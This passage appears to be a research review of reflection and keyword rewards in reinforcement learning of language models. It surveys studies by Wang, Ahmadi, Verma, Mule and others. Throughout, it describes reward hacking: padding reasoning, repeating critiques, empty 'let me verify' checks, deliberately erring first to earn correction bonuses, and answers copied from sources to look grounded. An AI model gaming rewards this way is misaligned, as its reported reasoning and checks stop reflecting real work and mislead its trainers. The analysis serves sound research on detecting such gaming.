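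The paper also leaves unclear what the reward measures. It defines the total reward as a weighted sum of accuracy, format and reflection, but gives neither the weights nor a formula or word list for the reflection term. Wang based the design on four behaviours: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. A program could look for phrases associated with these behaviours, or a language model could judge whether they occurred. Only the first would be a keyword reward, and a model could satisfy it much more easily by claiming to check its work without doing so.

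The reflection reward rose steadily during training, more so in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Wang treats this as strong evidence that the reward is essential for refining the models' reasoning, but any reward rises when a model learns to earn it, whether or not its reasoning improves. Prime Intellect's hidden reward for "silver" also rose, though the word did not improve the text.

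GRPO with the same three rewards lowered accuracy when Wang applied it after training both models to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions. On MATH-500, the larger model fell from 66.2% after imitation training to 57.6% after GRPO, and the smaller one fell from 58.2% to 50.0%. Wang attributes the losses to the small GRPO dataset and its mismatch with the imitation data. Without runs that omit the reflection reward, it is unclear whether that reward contributed to these losses or to the gains in the other models.

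### A reward for three lines of reasoning

Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) ran a better controlled test of structural rewards in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*. They had the language model Kimi K2 write 50 reward functions for GSM8K in five rounds. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on each function for 500 steps and gave Kimi K2 each round's rankings before the next round. Every training run also used the same three fixed rewards, two for layout and one for the answer.

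The reward that ranked first counts the non-empty lines in the reasoning block, regardless of what they contain. It gives 3 points for three or more lines, 2 for two and 1 for one, and subtracts a point if the block is missing.

The fixed rewards still made correctness worth more than extra lines of reasoning. They gave 5 points for perfect layout and 3 for an exact answer, and subtracted 1.5 for a wrong one. A perfectly formatted right answer with one line of reasoning earned 5 + 3 + 1 = 9, while an equally well-formatted wrong answer with three lines earned 5 − 1.5 + 3 = 6.5.

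With the line reward, the model answered 64.9% of the test questions correctly, compared with 43.8% when it trained on the fixed rewards alone. The 64.9% is probably inflated, because the researchers used the same test questions to choose the best of 50 rewards. They also trained the model on a combination of rewards with three random seeds, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. With that much variation, choosing the highest-scoring of 50 equally good rewards would add about 4 points, so selection explains only a small part of the 21-point gain.

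Some of the gain may come from putting answers inside the right tags, since the main accuracy figure counts only those answers. Accepting a number from anywhere in the response raised the line-reward model's accuracy only to 66.9%, but it raised the accuracy of another model, trained on three of the discovered rewards, from 58.5% to 67.7%. There is no such figure for the model trained on the fixed rewards, which may also have put some correct answers outside the tags.

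A model rewarded for writing three lines may pad its reasoning, so Ahmadi and colleagues checked for this. The trained model wrote 6.13 lines on average. Correct answers averaged 6.47 lines, and 63% of their lines contained arithmetic, compared with 5.51 lines and 51% for wrong answers. The researchers reason that padding would have made the two groups similar or reversed the difference, so they conclude that the model wasn't padding its reasoning with empty lines.

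The reward function ignores empty lines, so adding them would have earned nothing. But a model could still earn points by splitting one calculation over several lines or adding unnecessary sentences. Comparing the average number of lines in right and wrong answers wouldn't necessarily reveal this padding. If the model added two useless lines to every answer, both averages would rise by two and the difference between them would stay the same.

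A comparison with a model trained without the line reward would be more useful, but the audit gives no line counts for one. If that model also wrote six lines, the reward changed something other than the amount of reasoning. If it wrote one or two, the extra accuracy could come from working through the problem before answering. Another discovered reward, given for any arithmetic expression in the reasoning block, produced almost the same accuracy as the line reward, which supports the second possibility. The researchers acknowledge that their audit "does not rule out subtler hacks", and didn't examine whether any of the added lines were checks.

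Other structural rewards did serious damage. One subtracted a point if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the reasoning, to stop the model from copying it there. A model working out 17 × 24, for example, would lose a point for writing 408 in its reasoning. The model learned to avoid the right number in its reasoning and then guess, and its accuracy was 5.5%.

A second reward gave 3 points for reasoning of 100 to 400 characters. The model cut its reasoning short, and its accuracy was 9.4%. A third gave 5 points for a correct answer with at most 30 words of reasoning. This reduced accuracy to 3.0% because the model learned to write almost no reasoning and then give an arbitrary number. The paper attributes all three failures to strong penalties without a correctness gate, but that doesn't fit the third reward, which gave its bonus only for correct answers.

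The evidence for rewarding step markers is weaker. In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar and colleagues switched on the step reward and another reward, *r*_rep, at the same time, so any benefit could have come from either.

### A search agent with rising rewards and falling accuracy

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a run in which rewards for good behaviour made the results worse. The model was an agent with 4 billion parameters that answered questions by searching for information. Rewarding it only for correct answers had left it below a published agent with 3 billion parameters, and it often answered from memory without searching. Verma therefore rewarded several behaviours as well:

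reward = F1 + *w*₁ × grounding − *w*₂ × cost − *w*₃ × redundancy − *w*₄ × invalid actions.

F1 measures how much the words in the answer overlap with those in the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Grounding compares the answer with the passages the agent retrieved. The three penalties are for making many tool calls, repeating similar queries and writing calls that the program can't parse. The *w*s are weights.

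None of these terms rewards reflective words, but the detectors, like a keyword reward, rely on text. The training library gave the reward function only the transcript and the reference answer, so the function had to parse text to determine what the agent had done. An answer could therefore score well on grounding by using words from a retrieved passage, even if the passage did not support it.

At step 500, the agent gave exactly the right answer to about 26.8% of questions outside the training set. By step 1,000 this had fallen to 19.9%, while the training score had risen to about 0.50 and the grounding measure to about 88%. At step 1,302 the run collapsed, with outputs so long that they were cut off. Verma doubled the maximum length, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416, which suggests that the length limit wasn't the root cause.

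In the book's narrative, reward and accuracy diverge at step 1,302, but its timeline shows that accuracy had fallen 300 steps earlier. For most of that period, the run would have looked successful to someone watching only the training score.

Verma attributes the decline to the agent learning to search a lot and produce answers that looked grounded. The second part of this explanation fits the figures better than the first, because the agent was making only about one query per question at step 1,000 and the reward penalised extra calls. A single search followed by an answer copied from the results would score well on grounding, number of calls and redundancy even if the answer was wrong.

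### Tying the behavioural rewards to correctness

Changing the weights would still have let the agent collect behavioural points for wrong answers, so Verma changed the form of the reward. The new version multiplies all the behavioural terms by a gate that depends on F1:

reward = F1 + *g* × (behavioural terms), where *g* = F1 × sigmoid(F1).

The sigmoid function is 1/(1 + e^(−F1)). The gate is 0 when F1 is 0, about 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and about 0.73 when F1 is 1. An answer that shares no words with the reference receives no grounding reward, however well it matches the retrieved passages.

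This is a loose test of correctness. If the reference answer is "12 May 1916" and the agent answers "12 May 1961", two of the three words match and F1 is 0.67. The gate is then 0.44, so the agent gets 60% of the behavioural reward it would have got for the right date.

The gate also applies to the penalties, so when F1 is 0, an agent that makes ten redundant searches scores the same as one that makes a single sensible search. Under the original reward, the first agent would have scored lower.

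Verma prefers this smooth gate to one that switches from 0 to 1, partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. GRPO doesn't need that, since it never differentiates the reward. Verma also argues that the smooth gate can still distinguish between partly correct answers, which does apply to GRPO.

The book reports that the gate stopped the hacking, and the agent's best results use it. To find out which parts of the reward mattered, Verma trained agents with parts of the design changed:

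- With F1 alone, the agent made excessive tool calls and training collapsed.
- Without the gate, training survived but the results were worse and declined.
- With a constant gate, the results were the worst of these tests.

A constant gate multiplies the behavioural terms by the same number for right and wrong answers, so it only changes their weights. Its poor result supports the view that the gate helps because it is tied to correctness. The second test makes the original collapse harder to explain, because training with the ungated reward didn't collapse this time. Verma therefore credits the gate with improving results, but not with preventing collapse.

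The tests that would identify the exploited behaviour are unfinished. The run without the grounding reward ran out of memory at about step 618, the run without the cost penalty stopped at about step 250, and the run without the redundancy penalty had not begun. Changes unrelated to the reward also had large effects. For example, allowing the agent four turns per question raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points on questions that need several searches. The final agent's performance is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the gate alone.

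### What each study measured

The studies differ in whether they counted the rewarded feature, compared accuracy fairly and looked at the behaviour behind the feature.

| Study | Rewarded feature | Was the feature counted? | Accuracy comparison | Closest measure of the behaviour itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *REA-RL* | Density of four reflective words | Before and after training | Same set-up with and without the reward | Amount of text after the first answer |
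| Wang | Undefined reflection | Only as a reward curve | Another team's run | None |
| Ahmadi and colleagues | Non-empty lines | After training only | Same set-up with and without the reward | Share of lines with arithmetic |
| Verma | Grounding and economical tool use | During training | Same agent over time, with and without the gate | Overlap between answers and retrieved passages |

Only *REA-RL* reports both how often checking words such as "wait" and "check" appear and a controlled comparison of accuracy. Its 4.8-point gain could come from more checking, from longer reasoning of any kind, or from both. Separating these explanations would require reading the text after each checking word, in answers from before and after training, and recording whether the model recomputed anything.

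## In what ways do models game these rewards?

The clearest exploits of true keyword rewards are simple. Prime Intellect's small model put "silver" into texts about exercise. When one exact apology earned 5 points, models that read images produced needless refusals and stock phrases. Yao and colleagues designed the apology reward to maximise the pressure to hack, so it is a worst case.

Most other documented exploits involve rewards for length, layout, similarity or self-correction. These rewards also score text as a proxy for behaviour, so the exploits are useful evidence, but each would work on a keyword reward only if that reward had the same loophole.

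### Repeating what already scored

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge other models' work. Each judge read two responses to a prompt, wrote a critique and picked the better response. With only two options, a judge can often pick correctly for bad reasons, and about a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct picks came with a flawed critique. The researchers therefore added a bonus for critiques that made the same points as a human's, as measured by a language model.

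The researchers' first measure was recall, the share of the human's points that appear in the judge's critique. The judge learned to make as many criticisms as possible, which raised its training reward and lowered its benchmark scores. Recall had looked like the best choice on existing critiques. On 49 hand-labelled examples, the best recall-based scorer classified 46 correctly, while the scorer they adopted classified 42 correctly.

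The adopted scorer uses F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of the judge's points that match the human's). Including precision should discourage extra criticisms, but late in long training runs the judge began repeating the same critiques. Its responses became very long, and the similarity bonus rose while the outcome reward fell.

The paper doesn't explain how repetition raised F1, but double counting would raise it. Suppose the human makes two points, and the judge makes one of them plus an irrelevant one. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5, just short of what the bonus requires. If the judge states the shared point three times and the scorer counts each as a match, precision rises to 0.75 and F1 to 0.6, which earns the bonus.

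In response, the researchers told the scoring model to look for repeated arguments first, but they give no figures for how well this worked. Their published reward adds the bonus only when the judge picks the right response, so requiring a correct choice apparently didn't prevent the exploit.

A keyword reward that counts every match has the same weakness as this similarity reward, because ten copies of "let me verify" earn ten times the bonus. Rewarding only whether a phrase appears removes the incentive to repeat it, and *REA-RL* reduces that incentive by counting clustered cues once.

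### Filling space

In *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 to 4 billion parameters to answer questions about charts. One part of the reward gave 1 point for a response of 150 to 400 tokens, the same as for a correct answer. Some models that didn't reliably write out their reasoning reached the 150-token minimum by adding blank lines or repeating steps. This usually happened early in training and could make a run collapse permanently.

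The researchers gave half a point for 100 tokens so that the target would be easier to reach, and no length reward to responses with more than five newline characters in a row. The newline rule catches blank filler but not repeated steps, and they don't report how common either was before or after the change.

The exploit didn't depend on the amplification that makes small bonuses powerful in standard GRPO, evidently because the length bonus was as large as the reward for a right answer. According to the paper's formula, training divided by a group's standard deviation only when it was greater than 1. If only one of four rollouts earned the length point, its advantage would be +0.75, compared with +1.73 under standard GRPO.

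This kind of padding comes from rewarding length, so a keyword reward alone wouldn't cause it. A density rule would discourage it, because filler lowers the density of cues.

### Doing the minimum

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark. The model earned 3 points for a correct prediction and lost 3 for a wrong one. It also earned half a point each for including a "think" tag and the label "Answer:", and lost half a point for each one it omitted. The researchers wanted the model to explain its prediction, but no part of the reward depended on the explanation.

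After about 23,000 training steps, responses grew much longer and the reward dropped sharply. Responses then shrank to nine tokens and stayed there, while the reward recovered to its earlier level. The model now wrote only its prediction and what it needed to earn the format reward.

This was a format reward, but a keyword reward can fail in the same way. If the model were rewarded for writing "let me verify", it could add those three words to its nine tokens and still do no reasoning.

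The reasoning may have disappeared because the model could predict well without it. On the main test set, a Qwen model trained by imitation to output only the prediction got 77.1% of pairs right, more than any version trained to reason. Some of the reasoning models did better than it on two other test sets, but training rewarded accuracy only on problems like those in the main test set.

Mule and colleagues first tried a penalty for responses shorter than 600 characters, along with a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model. This replaced the earlier exploit with a new one, in which the model repeated three or four sentences before giving its prediction.

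Fine-tuning the model on a small set of explanations before reinforcement learning worked better. The model kept writing coherent explanations when trained with DAPO, the variant of GRPO used in the failed run, but with Dr. GRPO its explanations got shorter during training and often became superficial. For example, it might prefer an idea because it was "more recent" when neither description contained a date. Both versions scored 71.35%, so accuracy alone would not have shown which one still gave sensible reasons.

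### Putting text in the wrong place

In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. They prompted the model to reason inside "think" tags and then answer. A right answer in a valid format received 1 point, a wrong answer received 0, and an invalid format received -1.

The researchers compared outputs from different stages of training and found two exploits. At first, the model opened its reasoning with the answer, such as "The correct answer is C", and wrote much less. Later, it put its step-by-step reasoning before the opening tag. In one response, the tags contained only "Obstruction of the cystic duct". The format check evidently accepted this.

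The first exploit is more serious because once the model has stated an answer, the rest of its reasoning may only justify that choice. In the second, the model may still have reasoned before choosing, so the exploit mainly damages the layout.

When the researchers penalised early answers, the model found other ways to reveal them. They also saw no self-checking in its responses, and suggest encouraging self-checking by penalising very short reasoning. In Mule and colleagues' experiment, a similar penalty only led the model to repeat sentences.

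Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tried to prevent both exploits with this reward:

reward = correctness − 0.5 × early-answer penalty − 0.3 × misplaced-text penalty.

Correctness is 1 for a right answer in the correct format, 0 for a wrong answer in the correct format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The formula does not define a value for a right answer in the wrong format, even though a successful exploit could produce such an answer.

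The early-answer penalty resembles a keyword reward with the sign reversed. A small language model compares the meaning of the whole reasoning block with phrases such as "the correct answer is" and "the solution is B". If the closest match is above a threshold, the response loses points in proportion to the similarity. The misplaced-text penalty applies when too many words come before the opening tag.

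The first penalty is computed over the whole block, so it doesn't depend on where the answer appears. A response that reveals the answer immediately and then continues for several paragraphs might not resemble any of the short phrases, while a brief, sound argument that ends with "the correct answer is B" might resemble one.

Tarek and Beheshti trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 questions and tested each on 200 questions from the same source and 200 from another. The table compares these models with versions fine-tuned without the penalties. A violation is a response that breaks either rule.

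| Model and test questions | Violations, without → with penalties | Accuracy, without → with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, same source | 11% → 6% | 41% → 42% |
| Llama, other source | 32% → 36% | 20% → 15% |
| Qwen, same source | 23% → 5% | 34% → 40% |
| Qwen, other source | 45% → 20% | 19% → 19% |

Qwen's violations fell substantially on both tests. Each test had only 200 questions, so chance could explain all of Llama's changes. On the first test, the original Llama model had a violation rate of only 3%.

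The researchers measured violations with the same rules they used for the penalties. If a model learned to reveal answers in words the phrase list missed, as the *Med-RLVR* model did, its measured violation rate would also fall.

Another of their tests suggests that this matters little for misplaced text. Adding the penalties reduced misplaced text from 13% of responses to 2%. This improvement is fairly convincing, because a model can't avoid a word count by choosing different words. The test provides almost no evidence about the early-answer penalty, because early answers appeared in at most 1% of responses even without the penalties.

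Other measurements are inconclusive. Two language models graded responses for signs of reward hacking, but the correlation between their scores was zero. Human raters strongly preferred the penalised Llama model's responses to those of the original Llama, but that comparison can't separate the effect of the penalties from that of the rest of the training.

### Making a mistake in order to correct it

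A model can correct itself only if its first answer was wrong, so a reward for self-correction can give it an incentive to answer wrongly at first. This problem is relevant to SCoRe (Kumar et al., 2024), which trains a model to answer a question, look for errors and answer again.

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, reimplemented SCoRe for comparison with their own method. In the second stage of training, the total reward is

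*r*₁ + *r*₂ + 10 × (*r*₂ − *r*₁),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong. Two right answers earn 2 points, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 11. A model that can already solve the problem would therefore earn much more by getting it wrong first.

To guard against this, SCoRe's first stage rewards only the second answer and uses a strong KL penalty to keep the first answer close to what the original model would write. The second stage also rewards a correct first answer, but the one point it gives is small compared with the bonus.

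First answers improved in Abbasloo and Cheng's SCoRe runs, with average accuracy rising from 53.3% to 55.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 32.9% for Gemma-2 9B. Gemma improved less than under the other training methods, which brought it to about 37%, possibly because SCoRe's first stage holds first answers in place for half of the run.

Gemma's first answers also broke the required format about 5% of the time during SCoRe training, compared with less than 2% under every other method. An unreadable first answer counts as wrong, which makes the model eligible for the improvement bonus. The paper doesn't test whether the bonus caused the formatting failures.

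Abbasloo and Cheng's method has the model answer a question, argue against its answer, decide whether the argument's answer is right, and then give a final answer. They write that the exploit "has been observed in this codebase", but don't say how often or under which version of the reward.

Their published reward removes most of the incentive to start with a wrong answer. It gives 1 point for a right first answer, 0.4 for judging the opposing argument correctly, and usually 1 for a right final answer, or 2 if both the first answer and the opposing argument's answer were wrong. A model that is right throughout earns 2.4 points, and a model that starts with a mistake can earn at most the same. Without the point for the first answer, the model that is right throughout would earn only 1.4, while a model that reached the right answer after both earlier answers were wrong would still earn 2.4.

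To check for staged mistakes, the researchers compared models trained with their method to models trained only to answer correctly, measuring first-answer accuracy at matching points in training. If staged mistakes were common, accuracy should have been noticeably lower with their method. In the finished models, it averaged 55.6% for Qwen and 36.9% for Gemma with their method, compared with 54.1% and 37.0% for the models trained only to answer correctly.

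They also checked whether the model was just adopting the opposing answer, an easy way to "correct" a bad first answer. Final answers matched the opposing answer about 69% of the time when training rewarded only the first answer, and 39–42% of the time when it also rewarded the final answer and a correct judgment of the argument. The researchers note that neither check would catch a model that wrongly refuses to change its mind.

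Abbasloo and Cheng rewarded changes in correctness rather than particular words, but a keyword reward for "wait, that's wrong" could encourage the same behaviour within a single response. A model that would otherwise have written 408 immediately could write "17 × 24 = 418. Wait, that's wrong. It's 408" and earn both the phrase bonus and the outcome reward. This would be harder to detect because there is no separate first answer to score.

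### The empty check

A model can earn the full keyword reward with an empty check, such as "Let me verify. Yes, 408 is correct", without needing a mistake to correct. Simple rules can catch many of the other exploits by looking for repeated sentences, blank lines, very short responses or text before a tag. But a rule against empty checks would have to examine what follows the phrase, and even a calculation there could be copied from a few lines earlier.

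Empty checks are also hard to detect from training curves. They add only a few words and usually leave the answer unchanged, so response length and accuracy may not change suddenly. The keyword reward rises just as it would if the model were learning to check its work.

The main sign of empty checking would be lower accuracy than real checking would have produced, and the difference could be small. Long and colleagues' models lost 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points when their rechecks were suppressed, and a model that replaced all its real checks with empty ones might lose about as much. On a 500-question test, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so chance could easily hide the loss. Accuracy also tends to rise during training for other reasons, which could hide it too.

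Counting reflective words wouldn't reveal the problem either. *Trust, But Verify* found that models trained to verify their own solutions used "wait", "however", "alternatively", "retry" and "recheck" more than models trained without self-verification, and interpreted this as a positive effect of the training. The training didn't reward these words, but if it had, empty checks could have produced the same increase.

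A second, independent score can expose other kinds of reward hacking. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) sampled 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and compared the training reward with one based on GPT-4o's judgment. When the two diverged, the model was exploiting the verifier that scored its answers. This comparison would miss an empty check attached to a correct answer unless the second judge also assessed the check.

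There is little direct evidence that keyword rewards produce empty checks. *REA-RL* rewarded checking words but didn't classify the checks as real or empty, and Wang didn't examine the checks that resulted from the undefined reflection reward. The evidence may therefore be scarce because few researchers have measured empty checks, rather than because such checks are rare.

Indirect evidence makes the exploit plausible. Prime Intellect's models learned to add a rewarded word that did not improve the text. Sinha and colleagues show a chart model confirming a wrong value in its "verification" steps, although that model learned by imitation, without a keyword reward.

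An outcome reward gives some protection against empty checks, because a real check that fixes an error earns more. But in a sample that an expert labelled for Long and colleagues, only about 11% of rechecks corrected an error. In most of the other cases, an empty check would probably have led to the same answer and earned the same reward.

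## Does writing the words of a check make the model check?

The best argument for a keyword reward is that making a model write "wait" more often could lead to more real checks, even though the detector can't identify them. A language model generates each token based on all the text so far, including its own. Once it has written "wait", text that reconsiders the last step becomes more likely, because such text often follows the word in the training data.

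Let *c* be the share of answers that contain the cue, *r*₁ the chance of a real check in those answers, and *r*₀ the chance in the rest. The share of answers with a real check is

*c* × *r*₁ + (1 − *c*) × *r*₀.

Suppose a model writes "let me verify" in 5% of its answers. It checks its work in 60% of the answers with the phrase and 10% of those without it, so it checks 12.5% of its answers overall. If training raises the share of answers with the phrase to 90% and leaves both checking rates unchanged, the model checks 55% of its answers. But if the checking rate in answers with the phrase falls to 10% as the phrase spreads, the model checks only 10% of its answers, fewer than before training.

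The argument therefore holds only if the words cause checking and still cause it once a reward has made them common. Most of the evidence concerns the first condition and comes from experiments that inserted words into the output of models trained without a keyword reward. For example, Kou and colleagues found that OLMo-3 revised a correct step more than twice as often after "Wait" as after "Next".

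### One opening word

A single word can have a much larger effect than that. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, fixed the first two tokens of a base model's response and let the model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, the best opening they selected, a full stop and a blank line followed by "Okay", raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained with reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%.

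The opening also changed how often Olmo wrote about checking. Such phrases appeared in 97% of 2,000 responses that began with "Okay" and in 5% of 2,000 that began with "To". One "Okay" response included "Wait, let me double-check to make sure I didn't make any mistakes."

Longer answers don't fully explain the gain. "Okay" increased the average response length from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but some other openings produced responses about twice that long and scored below the model with no fixed opening. When the researchers cut all responses off at the same length, "Okay" was ahead at limits of 1,000 tokens and above. Ten random openings scored between 27% and 47%, so disrupting the start of the response isn't enough to explain it either.

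This is good evidence that a word can change the reasoning after it, but weaker evidence that the word makes the model check. "Okay" changes the whole style of the solution, and the model may do better because it works through the problem more slowly the first time. The 97% also comes from counting phrases, which would include empty checks.

The word's meaning seems to matter little. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a training dataset and retrained Olmo from an earlier checkpoint. The retrained model scored 37.2% on MATH-500 when its response opened with "Chicken", compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. The same retrained model scored 38.3% with "Okay" as the opening. Both of its scores are well below 78% because these runs used a tenth of the usual data for this stage. "Chicken" had become a reasoning cue because worked solutions followed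 it in the data.

An opening that explicitly promised to check the answer did worse than a casual one. An automated prompt optimiser wrote a 64-token opening for Qwen3-14B that promised to work methodically and ended with "thoroughly checking the final result". This opening raised accuracy to 79.3%, compared with 86.6% for "Alright,". The researchers ran the optimiser only once per model, so a better opening may exist.

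If a cue works through association, the same cue can fail in a different model. None of the openings the researchers tried worked for Llama-3.1-8B. Training could also change the association. If a model keeps getting a bonus for writing "let me verify" without doing anything useful afterward, it may learn that the phrase alone is enough. But some associations are hard to remove. "Okay" still worked after the researchers removed "okay" from the training data for that stage, possibly because the model had learned the link earlier.

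Reinforcement learning can find such openings without a bonus for them. During GRPO training on mathematics problems, the probability of opening with "Okay" rose from 14% to 65% in Olmo, and the probability of opening with "Alright," rose from 4% to 58% in Qwen. Fixing the opening before any training gave the same accuracy as about 100 steps of ordinary training in Olmo and 50 in Qwen. Further training with the opening fixed added little. A keyword reward for a cue this useful might save some steps, but the outcome reward would probably make the cue common anyway.

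The position of the word also matters. Inserting "Okay" at the start of Olmo's first or second paragraph raised accuracy from 38% to 69–71%. Inserting it at the start of any paragraph from the third to the sixth lowered accuracy to 23–30%. A detector that only matches the word would give the same bonus in every case.

### Changes of mind in a million solutions

A keyword reward for checking usually targets words in the middle of a solution, rather than an opening word like "Okay" that sets its tone. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) searched more than a million solutions for shifts in reasoning partway through. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B using GRPO, and tested them every 50 steps. The tasks were MATH-500 and, for the smallest model, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about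 sliding cars out of the way. The mathematics runs rewarded only correct answers.

Their detector first used a program to search the reasoning for a long list of cues, such as "wait", "actually", "I was wrong" and "contradiction". If the program found one, GPT-4o judged whether the model had then materially revised its plan, for example by rejecting an earlier result or switching methods. The researchers recorded a "reasoning shift" only if GPT-4o found such a revision, and recorded none when it was unsure.

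The second stage makes this stricter than a phrase detector, but it doesn't measure checking, because a check that confirms the answer never counts as a shift, and one that fixes an arithmetic error may not count either. The labels are also hard to validate. GPT-4o agreed well with the majority vote of human volunteers on 20 examples (a kappa of 0.79), but the volunteers agreed with each other only moderately (0.42).

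Shifts appeared in about 6.3% of solutions across all models and tasks. In the smallest model, solutions with a shift were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for those without one. That comparison is misleading because about 83% of the shifts came from Rush Hour, where the model solved almost nothing with or without a shift.

The mathematics results are more informative. The smallest model was right in 14.4% of solutions with a shift and 32.7% of those without. Among solutions to the same problem, the gap was about 8 percentage points. The larger models showed the same pattern, and shifts didn't become more helpful during training. As with the reflective words in earlier studies, a mistake may have caused both the shift and the wrong answer, so these results don't show that shifts do harm.

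### A second attempt with "Wait"

To test the effect of the words directly, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had each model answer a question twice, first normally and then with added text. For the second attempt, they kept the same settings and appended "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." The table gives the results on MATH-500, with the last two columns calculated from the published counts.

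| Model | Accuracy, first pass | Accuracy, second pass | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

The smallest model gained 8.4 percentage points over all 320,000 pairs of answers. It changed right answers to wrong ones at the same rate as it corrected wrong ones, and gained because it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that started with half its answers right would have gained nothing. Llama changed right answers to wrong ones at a higher rate than it corrected wrong ones, so the same sentence made it worse.

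The researchers also grouped the answers by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. In a larger set of 464,000 answers from the smallest model, the second pass raised accuracy by 15.4 points for the most uncertain fifth and by 5.8 points for the rest. They conclude that reconsideration helps most when the model is uncertain.

The experiment had no second attempt without the cue. How much this matters depends on whether the second prompt included the first solution, which the paper doesn't make clear. If the prompt didn't include it, the second pass was a fresh attempt, which without the cue should on average score the same as the first. The overall gain would then be a fair estimate of the cue's effect.

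If the prompt did include the first solution, the model could build on that work with a new allowance of tokens. The mathematics runs limited output to 750 tokens, so the second pass could have finished solutions that the limit had cut off in the first. In that case, almost any request to continue might have raised accuracy.

Under either reading, part of the larger gain for uncertain answers is probably regression to the mean. The researchers identified these answers from the first pass, and some of them probably came from attempts that had gone unusually badly. A new attempt would tend to go better even without "Wait".

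The study's results on uncertainty are mixed. In a small test with three other cues, such as "Hold on, this reasoning might be wrong", greater uncertainty in the first pass more than doubled the odds of a right answer in the second, after controlling for the problem and whether the first answer was right. The same kind of analysis on the much larger set of mathematics answers found no significant relationship. All three cues suggested that something was wrong, so the small test doesn't show whether a neutral sentence would have worked as well.

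### "Wait" at the site of an error

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) did include a control without the cue. Theron collected wrong solutions from four instruction-tuned models, using problems that each model sometimes solved, and had Claude Opus 5.5 find the first mistake in each solution by consulting a reference solution. He then cut each solution just after the mistaken step and had the model continue it eight times under each of several conditions.

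The models had been told to state their confidence after every step. In the control, Theron left these ratings unchanged. In a second condition, he kept them and added "Wait, I think Step *k* contains an error", where *k* was the number of the mistaken step. In a third, he replaced the ratings with 10% and added no words. The table shows how often the continuation reached the right answer and, in brackets, how often it contained a backtracking phrase.

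| Model | No cue | "Wait, I think Step *k* contains an error" | Confidence set to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4% (1.4%) | 37.0% (6.9%) | 27.5% (12.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% (7.7%) | 35.2% (18.4%) | 20.8% (33.9%) |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6% (4.4%) | 13.3% (16.2%) | 8.4% (10.9%) |
| Phi-4 | 3.0% (0.5%) | 43.0% (23.0%) | 24.5% (44.5%) |

The "Wait" sentence raised accuracy in all four models, by 7 to 40 percentage points. Phi-4's gain is the least certain, because it comes from only 25 solutions. Since the control also let the models continue from the same point, extra attempts can't explain these gains.

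How often a model uses backtracking phrases is a poor guide to how often it repairs its answer. In three of the models, the low confidence rating produced more backtracking phrases than the "Wait" sentence but fewer right answers. After the "Wait" sentence, Qwen reached the right answer in 37.0% of continuations but used a backtracking phrase in only 6.9%, so at least 30% of its continuations were right without such a phrase.

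Theron counted these phrases with a short regular expression that matches "wait", "mistake", "recalculat" and a few similar strings, much like the detector in a keyword reward. Of 100 matches he inspected, 94 were attempts to correct or recalculate something. A detector can therefore be precise at finding attempted corrections and still be a poor measure of how many errors a model repairs.

The "Wait" sentence also reveals that there is an error and where it is, which a model writing its own cue would not know. Theron needed a stronger model with the reference solution to supply this information. When Zhang and colleagues added only "Wait!" after a finished wrong answer, most of their models fixed fewer than 6% of errors. Their models and set-up were different, but the contrast suggests that much of the benefit in Theron's experiment came from showing the model where the mistake was.

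A model rewarded for writing "wait" has to place it somewhere, and these four models showed little ability to detect where it was needed. Their average stated confidence in a mistaken step was between 95.3% and 99.9%. Theron also calculated how often a model's confidence in its solution so far would be lower after a mistake than at the same point in sound reasoning, counting ties as half. The models scored between 50% and 56%, where guessing would give 50%.

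This may underestimate what the models can detect. Theron didn't test whether a model has some internal sign of an error that it fails to express as a percentage, or whether models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length are better at noticing mistakes.

Doubting a correct step can lead a model to a wrong answer. Theron also applied the confidence ratings to correct steps. Compared with a rating of 95%, a rating of 10% reduced the share of solutions that ended correctly by 3.5 percentage points in Qwen, 7.6 in Mistral, 13.0 in Llama and 18.1 in Phi-4. When the prompt also included an instruction to re-examine the work if confidence fell below 50%, Llama's loss grew to 22.8 points. Theron didn't test the "Wait" sentence on correct steps, so its effect there is unknown.

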